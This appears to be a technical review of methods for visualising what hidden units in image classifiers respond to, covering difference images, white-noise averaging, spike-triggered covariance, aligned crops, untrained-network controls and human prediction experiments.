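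Estimating a covariance matrix takes much more data than estimating a difference image. For MNIST, the difference image has 784 values and the covariance matrix has 307,720 distinct ones. Strongly correlated images make the estimation harder still. Aljadeff and colleagues simulated a cell with a single relevant feature and stimuli that had the correlations of natural photographs. With a dataset of moderate size, covariance analysis found no significant pattern, although the responses contained enough information to identify the feature. Small errors in estimating the very large variance of overall brightness had obscured it. Testing for significance only among patterns unrelated to overall brightness improved the sensitivity by a factor of ten or more.

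Spike-triggered covariance also places stricter requirements on the distribution of the images. Paninski proved that its usual form is reliable only for Gaussian stimuli. For some other distributions, even symmetric ones, it can return a pattern at right angles to the true one, because restricting one direction in non-Gaussian data can change the variance in all the others. Samengo and Gollisch showed that if the stimuli are equally likely in every direction, the variance along all irrelevant patterns changes by the same amount, so one can look for patterns that depart from this shared baseline. In one of their simulations the baseline was 0.8 instead of the expected 1. They extended the method to stretched distributions, but digits and photographs do not fit these either, so patterns found in real images are best treated as suggestions to test.

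The method can also miss a response that grows exponentially with w·x, because such a response shifts the mean of Gaussian stimuli but leaves their variance unchanged. The ordinary average easily detects that shift, so the two methods are best used together.

### Clustering before averaging

A simpler remedy is to sort the activating images into groups of similar images and average each group separately. For the four-pixel unit, the groups are 1100 and 0011. Subtracting the inhibiting average from each gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and its exact opposite. These two pictures show what activates the unit, and the combined picture was blank because they cancel out. Clustering suits a polysemantic unit, whose activating set may contain two or three unrelated kinds of image that make no sense when superimposed. The group averages are ordinary pictures that readers can interpret without knowing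 about eigenvectors, and they can also serve as starting points for optimised images.

Smaller groups give noisier averages. If there are 600 activating and 600 inhibiting images, and the pixel standard deviation is 0.3, splitting the activating images into six equal groups nearly doubles the standard error of the difference, from 0.017 to 0.032. The analyst must also choose the number of groups, because too few leave different features superimposed and too many produce pictures of individual images.

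The groups may reflect the dataset more than the unit. Any large set of MNIST digits, including the activating set of a unit with random weights, will form clusters that look like a 0, a 1 or a 7, so the clusters also need to be compared with those from the untrained network. Clustering the inhibiting set helps too, because if slanted 1s form a cluster in both sets, their presence among the activating images is little evidence about the unit. Clustering by pixels also does not match a feature across positions, since two copies of the same stroke four pixels apart may not overlap at all. Enough clusters will separate the positions, but the pictures for each one will be nearly identical.

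## Experiments that feed networks random noise

White noise removes the main distortion in a difference image because the pixels in white noise vary independently. Borji and Lin used it in the closest thing to a controlled test of averaging on small image classifiers. They published the study in December 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Most of the study concerns a network's output classes, and only a short part deals with hidden units.

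### Averages for each predicted digit

Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, and it labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. It had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a map), and a fully connected part at the end. They then fed it one million white-noise images. None contained a digit, but the network assigned one to each because it had no other possible output. Borji and Lin grouped the images by assigned digit and averaged each group.

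The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The network labelled most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. When given the ten averages as input, the network labelled each one as expected, except for the average for 8, which it labelled as 2. These digit shapes are better evidence than similar shapes in a difference image made from MNIST, where even random weights produce something digit-like. White noise contains no strokes, so any stroke in the average must come from the network.

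The noise averages did not look like digits for three other classifiers: logistic regression, a fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units, and a recurrent network. Logistic regression, which has no hidden units and computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit, still got 92.46% of the test digits right. Neither the fully connected network nor the recurrent network labelled any noise image as a 1.

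Borji and Lin measured how much information the pictures carry by using each set of ten as a crude classifier. They took the dot product of a test digit with each picture and chose the label of the picture with the highest result. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Pictures used as templates | Accuracy on MNIST test digits |
|---|---|
| Noise averages, convolutional network | 25.8% |
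| Noise averages, logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Averages of real digits | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression weights | 83.8% |

The convolutional network's averages looked more like digits than those of logistic regression, but they classified digits much less accurately. Borji and Lin suggest that the recognisable averages may mean that convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. A more mundane possibility is that shared filters and pooling make the pictures smoother by spreading each pixel's influence over its neighbours. In logistic regression, the noise averages estimate how the weights for one digit differ from those for the others, and these differences need not look like a digit.

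The 25.8% doesn't prove that the convolutional network's pictures are wrong, either. The network does not compare an image with ten fixed templates, so even a faithful summary of how it responds to noise could be a poor classifier of digits. The scoring rule is also crude, because it omits the constant that logistic regression adds for each digit. Without those constants, logistic regression drops from 92.46% to 83.8% when its own weights serve as templates. The noise averages are further handicapped because their strength depends on how often the network chooses each digit. If a label goes to the half of the noise images that score highest on some weighted sum, their average score is 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.755 if it goes to only the top tenth. A rarely chosen digit therefore gets a stronger template, and a dot product favours strong templates.

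On CIFAR-10, one million colour noise images gave averages that did not resemble the classes. Used as templates, these averages were right 23.71% of the time, only slightly less often than the recognisable MNIST averages. The mean training images of CIFAR-10 were right 28.69% of the time. Borji and Lin think the lack of resemblance may be because the objects in CIFAR-10 are less well aligned than the digits in MNIST.

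Another experiment tested whether the noise averages could influence the network's labels. When an image blended 20% digit with 80% noise average, the network gave it the label of that average 21.4% of the time, compared with a chance level of 10%. The figure was 99.4% when the mean of real digits replaced the noise average. However, the mean digits are much bolder, so the comparison was not at equal contrast.

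### Subtracting one average from the other

The two-digit experiments are closer to a difference image. Borji and Lin trained one network to separate 1 from 7 and another to separate 5 from 6. They blended digits with noise in various proportions, used about 10 million trials, and subtracted the average for one answer from the average for the other. They did this once with the complete blended images and once with only the noise in them. Both versions gave similar pictures, which highlighted regions where ink favoured one digit over the other.

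Averaging only the added noise is safer than averaging the complete images, because it leaves out the digits. A network that is nearly always right will put almost all the 1s in one group and almost all the 7s in the other, so subtracting the averages of the complete images gives roughly the mean 1 minus the mean 7, whichever pixels the network uses. Leaving out the digits isn't possible for a difference image made from real digits alone, because there is no added noise to average.

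Morgenstern, Rukmini and colleagues (2014), in *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience*, applied almost exactly this method to random noise. Each of their networks had 37 inputs, which carried the brightness of a small patch of a scene, and one output unit, which learned to rank the brightness of the central square against what is usual in such surroundings. They showed each trained network 15,000 random patterns, averaged those that drove the output above 75% of its maximum, and subtracted the average of those that left it below 25%. The result was positive at the central square, negative at the eight squares around it, and scattered around zero further out.

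This picture can be checked against the network, because each input passes through its own S-shaped function before the output unit adds them up. The function for the central square rose with brightness, and those for the neighbouring squares generally fell. If the pixels are independent, the subtraction must give every pixel in such a network the right sign, apart from sampling error. When brightening a pixel always raises the sum, that pixel will be brighter on average in patterns with high sums than in patterns with low ones. The argument fails for a network in which the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another.

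As a control, Morgenstern and colleagues also trained networks on the statistics of white noise instead of natural scenes. The centre-surround arrangement did not appear, so it was not an artefact of the wiring or the averaging. They acknowledge that discarding the patterns with intermediate responses is inefficient, but an analyst can collect as many new responses as needed from an artificial network.

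### How many noise images, and of what kind

In Borji and Lin's MNIST experiment, the averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images, or about 1,000 per digit if the network had divided them evenly. With a pixel standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.01 at each pixel. Patterns that become visible then are probably not much stronger than a hundredth of the full brightness range, and they look bold only because the colour scale is stretched.

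The averages are less reliable when a network divides the noise images unevenly among the classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, a network assigned 484,047 of one million partly structured noise images to one class and three to another. An average of three noise images is practically meaningless, but it would be displayed at the same size as the others. The problem is severe with 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin tried seven networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the best one assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. When its averages were used as templates, they were right 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The noise images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had learned from images of 224 by 224, and this mismatch probably hurt the results.

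Structured noise reduces the number of images needed. To make it, Borji and Lin described all 60,000 MNIST training images as sums of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches of various sizes, positions and orientations. They found the 250 main patterns of variation in the wavelets' strengths and combined those patterns at random. The resulting images are blotchy, with faint stroke-like marks. With one million of these images, the accuracy of the templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5% on MNIST, but a similar procedure lowered it from 23.71% to 21.67% on CIFAR-10. Borji and Lin also generated noise with two autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images, and stopped training them early so that their output only faintly resembled digits. About 100 of these images were enough to produce recognisable averages.

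However, structured noise loses the main advantage of white noise. If the noise already contains digit-like shapes, its averages will too, so some of the improvement on MNIST may come from the noise rather than from the network. The pixels are also correlated, so the average mixes the effects of different pixels, as it does with real images. An analyst who uses structured noise therefore needs an untrained network as a control, which is much less necessary with white noise.

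### Finding a planted patch

Borji and Lin tested whether noise averages could expose a feature they had planted in a network. They drew a small x, three pixels wide, in the top-left corner of half the 0s in the MNIST training set and relabelled those images as 1. In a second training set, they put a c-shaped patch in the top-right corner of half the 8s and relabelled them as 9. The networks classified clean test digits almost perfectly but misclassified every 0 or 8 that carried the patch. In both cases, the noise averages resembled the earlier ones except for a strong new spot where the patch had been. In a third test, they added an H-shaped patch to half the CIFAR-10 birds and relabelled them as "cat", and the noise averages again revealed the patch's location.

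A difference image made from clean MNIST digits would miss such a patch, because its corners stay white even if the network depends strongly on those pixels. Noise reaches the corners as often as the centre. For comparison, Borji and Lin averaged the gradient of the network's error over real training digits, and this average showed only a slight trace of the patch. This is probably because a unit that detects the x outputs zero when the corner is black, and a ReLU unit that outputs zero passes on no gradient. Some noise images happen to resemble the x closely enough to activate the unit.

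This is the most convincing experiment in the study because the right answer was known in advance. However, it used only three patches, and the experimenters already knew where to look for them. They did not measure how often an untouched network shows a suspicious spot. The result also concerns output classes, so it does not establish that the average for a single hidden unit would reveal a planted feature equally well.

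### Hidden units

To visualise hidden units, Borji and Lin used the spike-triggered average, which weights each noise image by the unit's activation. They fed one million noise images to each network and visualised units in both convolutional layers of an MNIST network and in four layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Each unit is one position in a filter's map, so it depends on a fixed patch of the image. This patch is 5 by 5 pixels in the first MNIST layer, 14 by 14 in the second, and the entire image in the deepest CIFAR-10 layer.

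The CIFAR-10 network used tanh in place of ReLU to avoid dead filters, so its pictures describe the tanh version. A ReLU filter that outputs zero for every noise image might still respond to photographs, and switching to tanh does not reveal what it would have responded to. Usefully, though, tanh gives negative values for negative sums, so images that inhibit a unit enter the average with a minus sign. This makes the result more like a difference image than a ReLU average is.

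Many of the pictures looked like oriented edges. Borji and Lin report that the pictures and the learned weights are "exactly the same" on both datasets, but the weights they print for comparison come only from the first layer. A match is expected there because, by Stein's lemma, a first-layer unit's average in Gaussian white noise is its weight vector times a constant, whether the activation function is ReLU or tanh. With one million images, the average for a ReLU unit with 27 weights and no bias, such as a 3-by-3 colour filter, should point within about half a degree of the true weights. The match shows that the procedure works for first-layer units, whose weights can be read directly, but it is little evidence about deeper units.

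A second-layer unit has no weights on pixels to match, but there is still something definite to compare its picture with. Suppose, leaving pooling aside, that the unit's pre-activation adds up the activations of first-layer ReLU units, that vⱼ is its weight on unit j, and that wⱼ is that unit's own weight vector. Weighting Gaussian white-noise images by this pre-activation then gives a picture proportional to

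Σ pⱼ vⱼ wⱼ,

where pⱼ is the fraction of noise images that activate unit j. This is the sum of the products of weights along every path, with each path scaled by how often it is open. If the noise is centred on zero and there are no biases, every pⱼ is one half, and the average has exactly the shape of the plain sum of path products.

In this formula, the terms of two first-layer units with opposite weights cancel if the second-layer unit adds them equally. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives an example from AlexNet, a photograph classifier, in which a second-layer unit receives input from two edge filters with opposite contrast. When Fu passed a square and its photographic negative through just these two filters, the unit's output was nearly identical for both.

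Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, found such cancellation on a larger scale. They trained a two-level model of the visual cortex on unlabelled patches of natural images and visualised its units using spike-triggered averages. The averages showed clear striped patches for first-level units but had "no noticeable linear structure" for second-level units. The second-level units did respond to images, since a simple decoder could use their activity to identify which of 15 kinds of texture an image showed with 87.6% accuracy, compared with only 19.4% using first-level activity. Covariance analysis of the second-level units did reveal preferences for particular orientations and stripe widths.

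*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) had already used covariance analysis on units that its model was designed to make complex. It reports several excitatory and several suppressive patterns for each of four example units, found with 500,000 random colour images of 10 by 10 pixels.

Averages sometimes work beyond the first layer. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) presents response-weighted averages for convolutional networks that predict the activity of cells in the retina, and the second-layer pictures are more varied than those of the first layer. Researchers also still use the method on simulated brain cells. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) uses 100,000 Gaussian noise images to map the cells in a model of the visual cortex. Like most of this later work, it concerns a model of a biological visual system,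 not an image classifier.

### The distance between noise and real images

The main objection to all these experiments is that noise looks nothing like the images on which a network was trained. For example, a unit that detects a stroke might have weights of +0.1 on 50 pixels and −0.1 on 50 pixels beside them. A perfectly fitting white stroke on a black background gives a sum of 5. Noise that is uniform between 0 and 1 gives sums centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.29, and the largest sum among a million noise images would be about 1.4, far below the value for a real stroke. This doesn't matter in the first layer, where the weights are the same for every image. In deeper layers, the average describes how the unit behaves when the features it normally receives are almost absent.

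Borji and Lin's own data support the objection. They compared the average activity of several layers of the CIFAR-10 network for noise and for real images. The two were very similar in the fully connected layer, just before the decision, but less so in the convolutional layers. Their two-digit templates offer some reassurance, though only about the output of a very small network. These templates faded as the proportion of digit in the blend fell, but the template from pure noise still resembled the one from images that were 30% digit.

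Fu found a related weakness with bars, the simple stimuli that neurophysiologists often use to locate the region a cell responds to. In AlexNet and two deeper classifiers, maps made with bars became unreliable beyond the early to middle layers, where bars drive units less strongly than natural images do. One third-layer unit in AlexNet responded to a magenta spot near the centre of its region, but the map made with black and white bars placed the response on one side. Noise, like bars, may lack the features that drive deep units.

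An analyst can move the noise closer to real images by adding it to one. xcorr's *Reverse correlation* (2020), an article on a neuroscience blog, explains that a noise average estimates a unit's gradient, smoothed over the region the noise covers. The picture therefore changes with the size, shape and centre of that region. Moving the centre can produce a usable picture of a unit whose average would otherwise cancel. For a unit that computes the absolute value of w·x, noise around zero gives a blank picture. If the centre moves two standard deviations of the noise along w, the gradient is +w for 97.7% of the images and −w for the rest, and the average recovers 95% of w. xcorr notes that neurophysiologists did something similar in 1978, when they mapped complex cells by keeping one line fixed and varying another. However, each picture then describes the unit only near one image.

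Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, added 20,000 patterns of structured noise to a face halfway between the average male and the average female face. They recorded whether two networks, VGG-Face and AlexNet, classified each image as male or female. VGG-Face was originally trained to identify people, and AlexNet to recognise objects. For each network, they subtracted the average noise for one answer from the average noise for the other to produce a picture. The VGG-Face picture correlated at 0.73 with the picture from 16 human observers, and the AlexNet picture at −0.04. Both networks had learned the task, with VGG-Face classifying 98.6% of test faces correctly and AlexNet 89.3%.

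Song and colleagues then matched 26,902 real faces against each picture as a template. The VGG-Face picture separated the sexes well, with average scores 1.62 standard deviations apart. The AlexNet picture gave a difference of −0.35, so male faces matched the "female" template slightly better than female faces did. AlexNet itself was right about nine times in ten, so its noise average was a poor guide to how it classified real faces, even though the noise had been centred on a face.

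## What averages of real images have shown

Real images contain the features that a network learned to use, so averaging them avoids the main objection to using noise. But their pixels are correlated, unlike those in white noise. Published examples range from an informal experiment on a small digit classifier to a systematic study of a large photograph classifier, and most leave out the subtraction.

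### Skycak's experiment on MNIST

Justin Skycak trained a fully connected network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 64 units each and ten output units. In *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, he reports that a typical image activated about three units strongly and ten mildly, while the rest stayed inactive. He wanted to know what each unit responded to.

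He first made pictures from the weights, using the sums of path products for deeper units. The pictures looked like random noise in every layer, although the network classified digits properly. He then averaged all the images in the dataset, weighting each one by the unit's activation, and these pictures looked like digits.

Unlike the full recipe, this method subtracts nothing. If a is the unit's activation, the weighted average equals

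mall + Cov(x, a)/E[a].

The first term is the average digit, so only the second term depends on the unit. If a unit is active for a fraction f of the images, always at the same strength, the second term is (1 − f) times the difference between the average of the images that activate it and the average of those that don't. A unit that is active for 80% of the images keeps only a fifth of that difference, so its picture is mostly a smudge. In Skycak's network, about 13 of the 128 hidden units responded to any one image, so a typical unit was active for about a tenth of the images and would keep about 90% of the difference.

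Skycak describes the path-multiplied picture as the image that activates a unit most. For images of a fixed length, this is true in the first layer but not necessarily in the second. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) object that combining weights this way bypasses the nonlinearities between layers. For example, a second-layer unit might add the activations of two ReLU units with weights (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The path products add up to (0.2, 0.6), and an image of length one in that direction gives the second-layer unit an activation of 0.63. The image (1, 0) activates only the first ReLU unit, but it gives the second-layer unit an activation of 1. The contrast between noisy weights and digit-like averages is therefore easiest to interpret in the first layer.

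### Why the weights look like noise

Skycak's explanation is that training shapes a unit only within the small region of image space that the data occupy. The weights start out random, and training changes them just enough to classify the digits, so the unit's response to every other kind of image stays much the same. A picture of the weights includes this leftover randomness, which an average of digits cannot show. He uses the same idea to explain why a noise-like pattern laid over a digit can fool a network.

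*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this for training images that lie entirely within a linear subspace, when gradient descent trains the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network. Each update to a unit's weights is a combination of training images, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. MNIST only approximates this condition, but 86 of its 784 principal components account for 90% of the variance. Random starting weights are spread evenly over all 784, so only 11% of their squared length lies along those 86. Training would have to make the weights along the 86 components nearly three times as large to match the random weights along the other 698. A unit could therefore learn a good deal and still have weights that look random.

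Retraining the network could test this explanation. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make a network less sensitive to changes outside the data. If Skycak is right, the same measures should remove much of the noise from his weight pictures. Results from other kinds of network suggest that path products need not look like noise. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) reports blobs and small strokes in the first layer of a network that learned to model digits, and edge detectors and digit shapes in deeper layers. Erhan and colleagues also found recognisable parts of features when they combined the 100 most strongly connected first-layer filters in a deep belief network, which learns to generate images like its training data.

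### Why the averages look like digits

Skycak's account explains the noise in the weights, but the averages have a simpler explanation, which is that the pixel covariance makes even a random unit's average look like a digit. The 86 leading principal components of MNIST have, on average, about 73 times the variance of the other 698. For a first-layer unit with random weights, the part of the picture that depends on the unit would therefore consist almost entirely of those 86 components.

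Untrained units would not all give the same picture either. *HalfNet* (2026) trains only the output weights of an MNIST network in one experiment, leaving the weights of its 64 hidden units random, and the network still achieves good accuracy. The random units' activations must therefore differ from digit to digit, so one unit's average might resemble a 0 and another's a 7.

Both explanations may be correct, since one concerns the weights and the other the averages. But the digit-like pictures are not evidence that training made the units respond to digit features. To establish that, Skycak would have to show that the averages changed during training.

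*Kernel similarity matching with Hebbian neural networks* (2022) reports almost the reverse of Skycak's result. The weights in its digit networks looked like blends of whole digits. The activation-weighted averages, after whitening with a ridge constant of 0.1, looked like fine-grained patterns in one variant and sometimes like strokes and edges in another. The comparison is loose because these networks learn by a different method from Skycak's, but the result fits the view that much of the digit-like appearance of plain averages comes from the pixel covariance.

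### A version with the subtraction

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) use a method very close to the full one. They trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units. For each hidden unit, they averaged all the training images that activated it and subtracted the average of all those that did not. They call the result a feature balance map and use red for regions that support activation and blue for those that suppress it. The main difference is that they split the images at zero pre-activation instead of taking the two extremes.

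If a unit computes one weighted sum of Gaussian pixels and zero is its median activation, splitting the images at zero gives a picture with 45% of the contrast that the top and bottom 10% would give. But each set is five times as large, which also reduces the standard error to 45%, so the fainter picture is about as reliable.

Yerrapati and colleagues print maps for three hidden units and several output classes, and report that the class maps reveal "class-dependent structural patterns". An accurate classifier will always produce such patterns, because the subtraction mostly compares one digit's average with that of the others, as it did with Borji and Lin's complete images of 1s and 7s. A hidden unit's map could also mostly compare digits if the unit is active mainly for 0s and 6s. An analyst can check by shuffling the unit's values among images of the same digit and remaking the map. If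 the map hardly changes, it shows which digits activate the unit but not which strokes matter within a digit.

They also plotted the weights from the hidden units to the outputs, and concluded that every digit depends on a combination of units. For example, unit 8 supports the digit 0 and counts against the digit 3. An obvious next step would be to check whether unit 8's map is red where 0s have ink and 3s do not, but they do not report doing this.

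### Averaging aligned crops

In photographs, the main obstacle to averaging is that objects appear in different places. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, get round this by averaging crops. They studied VGG-M, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. For each filter in its five convolutional layers, they collected up to 100 crops with at least 70% of the filter's maximum activation. They call the resulting picture the Neuron Feature:

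NF = (1/N) × Σ wⱼIⱼ.

Here N is the maximum number of crops, Iⱼ is a crop, and wⱼ is the activation for that crop divided by the highest activation for any image. If fewer than N crops pass the cut-off, the formula makes the picture darker. Dividing by the sum of the weights would avoid this.

The weighting makes little difference because every weight lies between 0.7 and 1. With 100 crops, the weighted average is at least as stable as a plain average of 97. The Neuron Feature is therefore almost the same as mA, the average of the activating set, and contains no information about what inhibits the unit. Leaving out the subtraction matters less here than on MNIST, because crops from random places in photographs average to a nearly even grey instead of a digit-like smudge.

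Cropping works because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so the pattern that triggers it is always in roughly the same place relative to the peak response. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) defines a unit's effective receptive field as the area of the original image that can influence it. In VGG-M this area is 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 27 in the second, and 75, 107 and 139 in the next three. A crop of this size lines up the patterns and discards only pixels that could not have affected the unit. For a first-layer filter, it keeps 49 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph.

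The alignment becomes coarser with depth. In the last three convolutional layers, neighbouring positions in a filter's map are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so a pattern may be up to 8 pixels off in either direction. If all these offsets were equally common, stripes that repeat every 64 pixels would keep 90% of their contrast in the average, stripes that repeat every 32 would keep 64%, and stripes that repeat every 16 would disappear. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because well-placed patterns tend to give the strongest responses and so enter the top 100.

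### Blur as a measure of variety

Many of the Neuron Features are easy to recognise. The first layer has oriented edges, and the second has textures, blobs, bars and curves. In deeper layers, Rafegas and colleagues found dog faces, human faces, cars and flowers. Other Neuron Features are blurred, which they attribute to high variability among the crops.

A short calculation makes this link precise. Rescale every crop to have a mean of zero and the same contrast, and let r be the average correlation between pairs of crops. The contrast of an average of n crops, relative to that of a single crop, is then

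√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r).

An average of 100 unrelated crops has about 10% of the contrast of a single crop, and if the correlation between crops is r = 0.25, it has about 51%. An analyst could print this percentage beside each picture so that readers don't have to judge the blur by eye.

Crops can differ for different reasons, and low contrast does not distinguish between them. A unit that responds to cars of every colour may have a picture as blurred as that of a polysemantic unit that responds to cars and dogs. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that units with blurred pictures represent objects only in combination with other units. That may be true of some, but a unit that reliably detects dogs in any pose would also have a blurred picture.

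Sorting the images first can help tell these cases apart. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) took the 1,000 images or crops, out of 50,000 images, that most activated each hidden unit they examined. They grouped these by the activations in the unit's own layer and averaged the 15 nearest to the centre of each group. Grouping by activations instead of pixels can bring together photographs of the same thing in different positions. They used the averages as starting points for optimised images, then looked for variety among the optimised images. They saw no notable variety in the first two layers of an AlexNet-style network. From the third layer up, the images for a single unit differed in rotation, pose and colour, and eventually in the type of object. One unit in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and a single average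 of all these would probably show little more than blue water.

### Colour and class selectivity

Rafegas and colleagues use the Neuron Feature to measure how colour selective a unit is. They find the direction in colour space along which the picture's pixels vary most, giving less weight to pixels where the crops disagree. The index is the angle between this direction and the grey axis, divided by 90 degrees, so a picture in shades of grey scores zero. By this measure, about 40% of the units in the first layer and 30% in the second are colour selective, compared with around 20% in deeper layers. In a separate test, converting the test photographs to greyscale raised the network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%, which confirms that it relies on colour.

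The index can miss units that respond to any bright colour, because crops in many colours average to grey. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) use a more direct index, which compares a unit's activation for its top 100 crops with its activation for greyscale copies of them. They applied it to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found slightly fewer colour-selective units than object classifiers usually have.

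They also made Neuron Features for CLIP. The distribution of hues among the colour-selective ones correlated strongly (0.965) with the distribution in ImageNet. This may mean that the units adapted to the colours most common in training. However, the common colours may also come from the photographs used to make the pictures, so the correlation alone does not show that the units adapted.

The class selectivity index uses the labels of the top images instead of the picture. If N crops come from M different classes, the index is

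(N − M)/(N − 1),

which is 1 when they all come from one class and 0 when each comes from a different class. Rafegas and colleagues found no class selectivity in the shallow layers overall, though they mention a few exceptions, such as a second-layer unit for digital clocks. About 5% of the units in the third layer were quite selective. In the fifth layer more than half scored above 0.6, which means that their 100 crops came from about 40 classes or fewer.

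They don't give a chance level, but it is easy to calculate. A hundred images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes would cover about 95 classes, giving an index of 0.05. A score of 0.6 is therefore far above chance. The index is crude in another way, since it counts a class with one crop the same as a class with fifty. A unit with 61 ladybird crops and one crop from each of 39 other classes scores the same as a unit whose crops are spread evenly over 40 classes.

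### What carries over to small networks

Skycak could average whole images at any depth because MNIST digits are small and already centred. Rafegas and colleagues had to align the images themselves, which is possible only in layers where each unit corresponds to a position in the image, so their Neuron Features cover VGG-M's convolutional layers but not its fully connected ones.

Even small photographs may be too varied for averaging to give an interpretable image of a hidden unit in a fully connected network. Erhan and colleagues switched on one hidden unit in a deep belief network, had the network generate images, and averaged them. On MNIST, the average looked like one digit or two superimposed digits. For 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, the samples for each unit shared a single pattern, but at 20 by 20 pixels they were so varied that the average was uninterpretable. Although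 these images were generated rather than taken from a dataset, the same problem may arise with CIFAR-10, whose photographs are larger still.

A small convolutional network is a better candidate. If it has three layers of 3-by-3 filters, with 2-by-2 pooling after each of the first two, its units respond to areas 3, 8 and 18 pixels wide. Cropping should work well in the first two layers, but third-layer crops cover almost a third of a CIFAR-10 image and will vary much more. An analyst can add the missing subtraction by averaging a second set of crops, taken where the filter's pre-activation is lowest, and subtracting that average from the first. It is best to leave out crops that extend beyond the edge of the photograph, because the padding would appear as bands in the picture.

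### The missing untrained-network control

No known study that averages dataset images for hidden units, including those from 2025 and 2026, compares its pictures with those from an untrained network or with those made after shuffling a unit's activations among the images. Shuffling is the easier test to pass. It reduces a difference image to sampling error and Skycak's weighted average to the average digit, so any stable difference between units is enough to pass.

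Comparison with an untrained network is a harder test, because an untrained network's units also respond more to some images than to others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The 2025 paper reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and warns that an effect may be large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. It suggests randomising either the whole network or only one block. For a hidden unit, randomising only its layer would show how much of the picture depends on what that layer learned.

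*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) argued that if an untrained network gives a similar visualisation to a trained one, the visualisation reveals only the network's architecture. The closest thing to this comparison for averages is *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), by Baek, Song and colleagues. They found that about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with random weights responded more strongly to faces than to other images. Chance alone would produce about 20 at their significance threshold.

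To picture what these units responded to most strongly, Baek and colleagues fed the network 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs at random positions, then summed the images for each unit, weighted by its response. They added new blobs to the result and repeated the process 100 times. The final pictures looked like faces, while units selective for flowers gave flower-like pictures. The repetition makes this method closer to optimisation than to a single average, and the researchers had chosen the units for their response to faces. The recognisable shapes still came from random weights and blobs. An average of photographs should produce such shapes more easily, because the photographs already contain them.

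## Whether activating and inhibiting images help people predict a unit

Several research groups have tested whether people can use images from the two ends of a unit's ranking to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. All of them showed participants separate images, never averages or difference images, so the results support only limited conclusions about those. If people learn little about a unit from nine inhibiting photographs, the average of such photographs probably won't show them a recognisable object or texture either, because averaging discards detail. This reasoning fails for small differences in position, since a slight excess of ink at one spot is invisible in any nine digits but may be clear in the average of 600. The experiments also used large classifiers trained on photographs, which line up much less well than MNIST digits.

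### Choosing between two new images

Most of the later tests build on one by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit on one side and nine that strongly inhibited it on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's ranking, and participants had to pick the activating one. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The units were filters in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers averaged each filter's map before ReLU to get one number per photograph, so they ranked the photographs by pre-activation, as is done when making a difference image.

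The reference images were either photographs or optimised images, which a computer had altered to raise or lower the unit's value. The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units. The experts did not do significantly better than the laypeople. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the main comparison online with 260 people.

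| Experiment | References shown | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | 9 activating, 9 inhibiting | 92% | 82% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 9 activating, 9 inhibiting | 91% | 72% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 1 activating | 73% | 64% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, online repeat | 9 activating, 9 inhibiting | 84% | 65% |

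Without any references, accuracy was close to chance. In a two-choice test, guesses are right about half the time, so accuracy overstates how often participants know the answer. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5k. An accuracy of 92% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 84% of trials, and 73% to knowing it in 46%.

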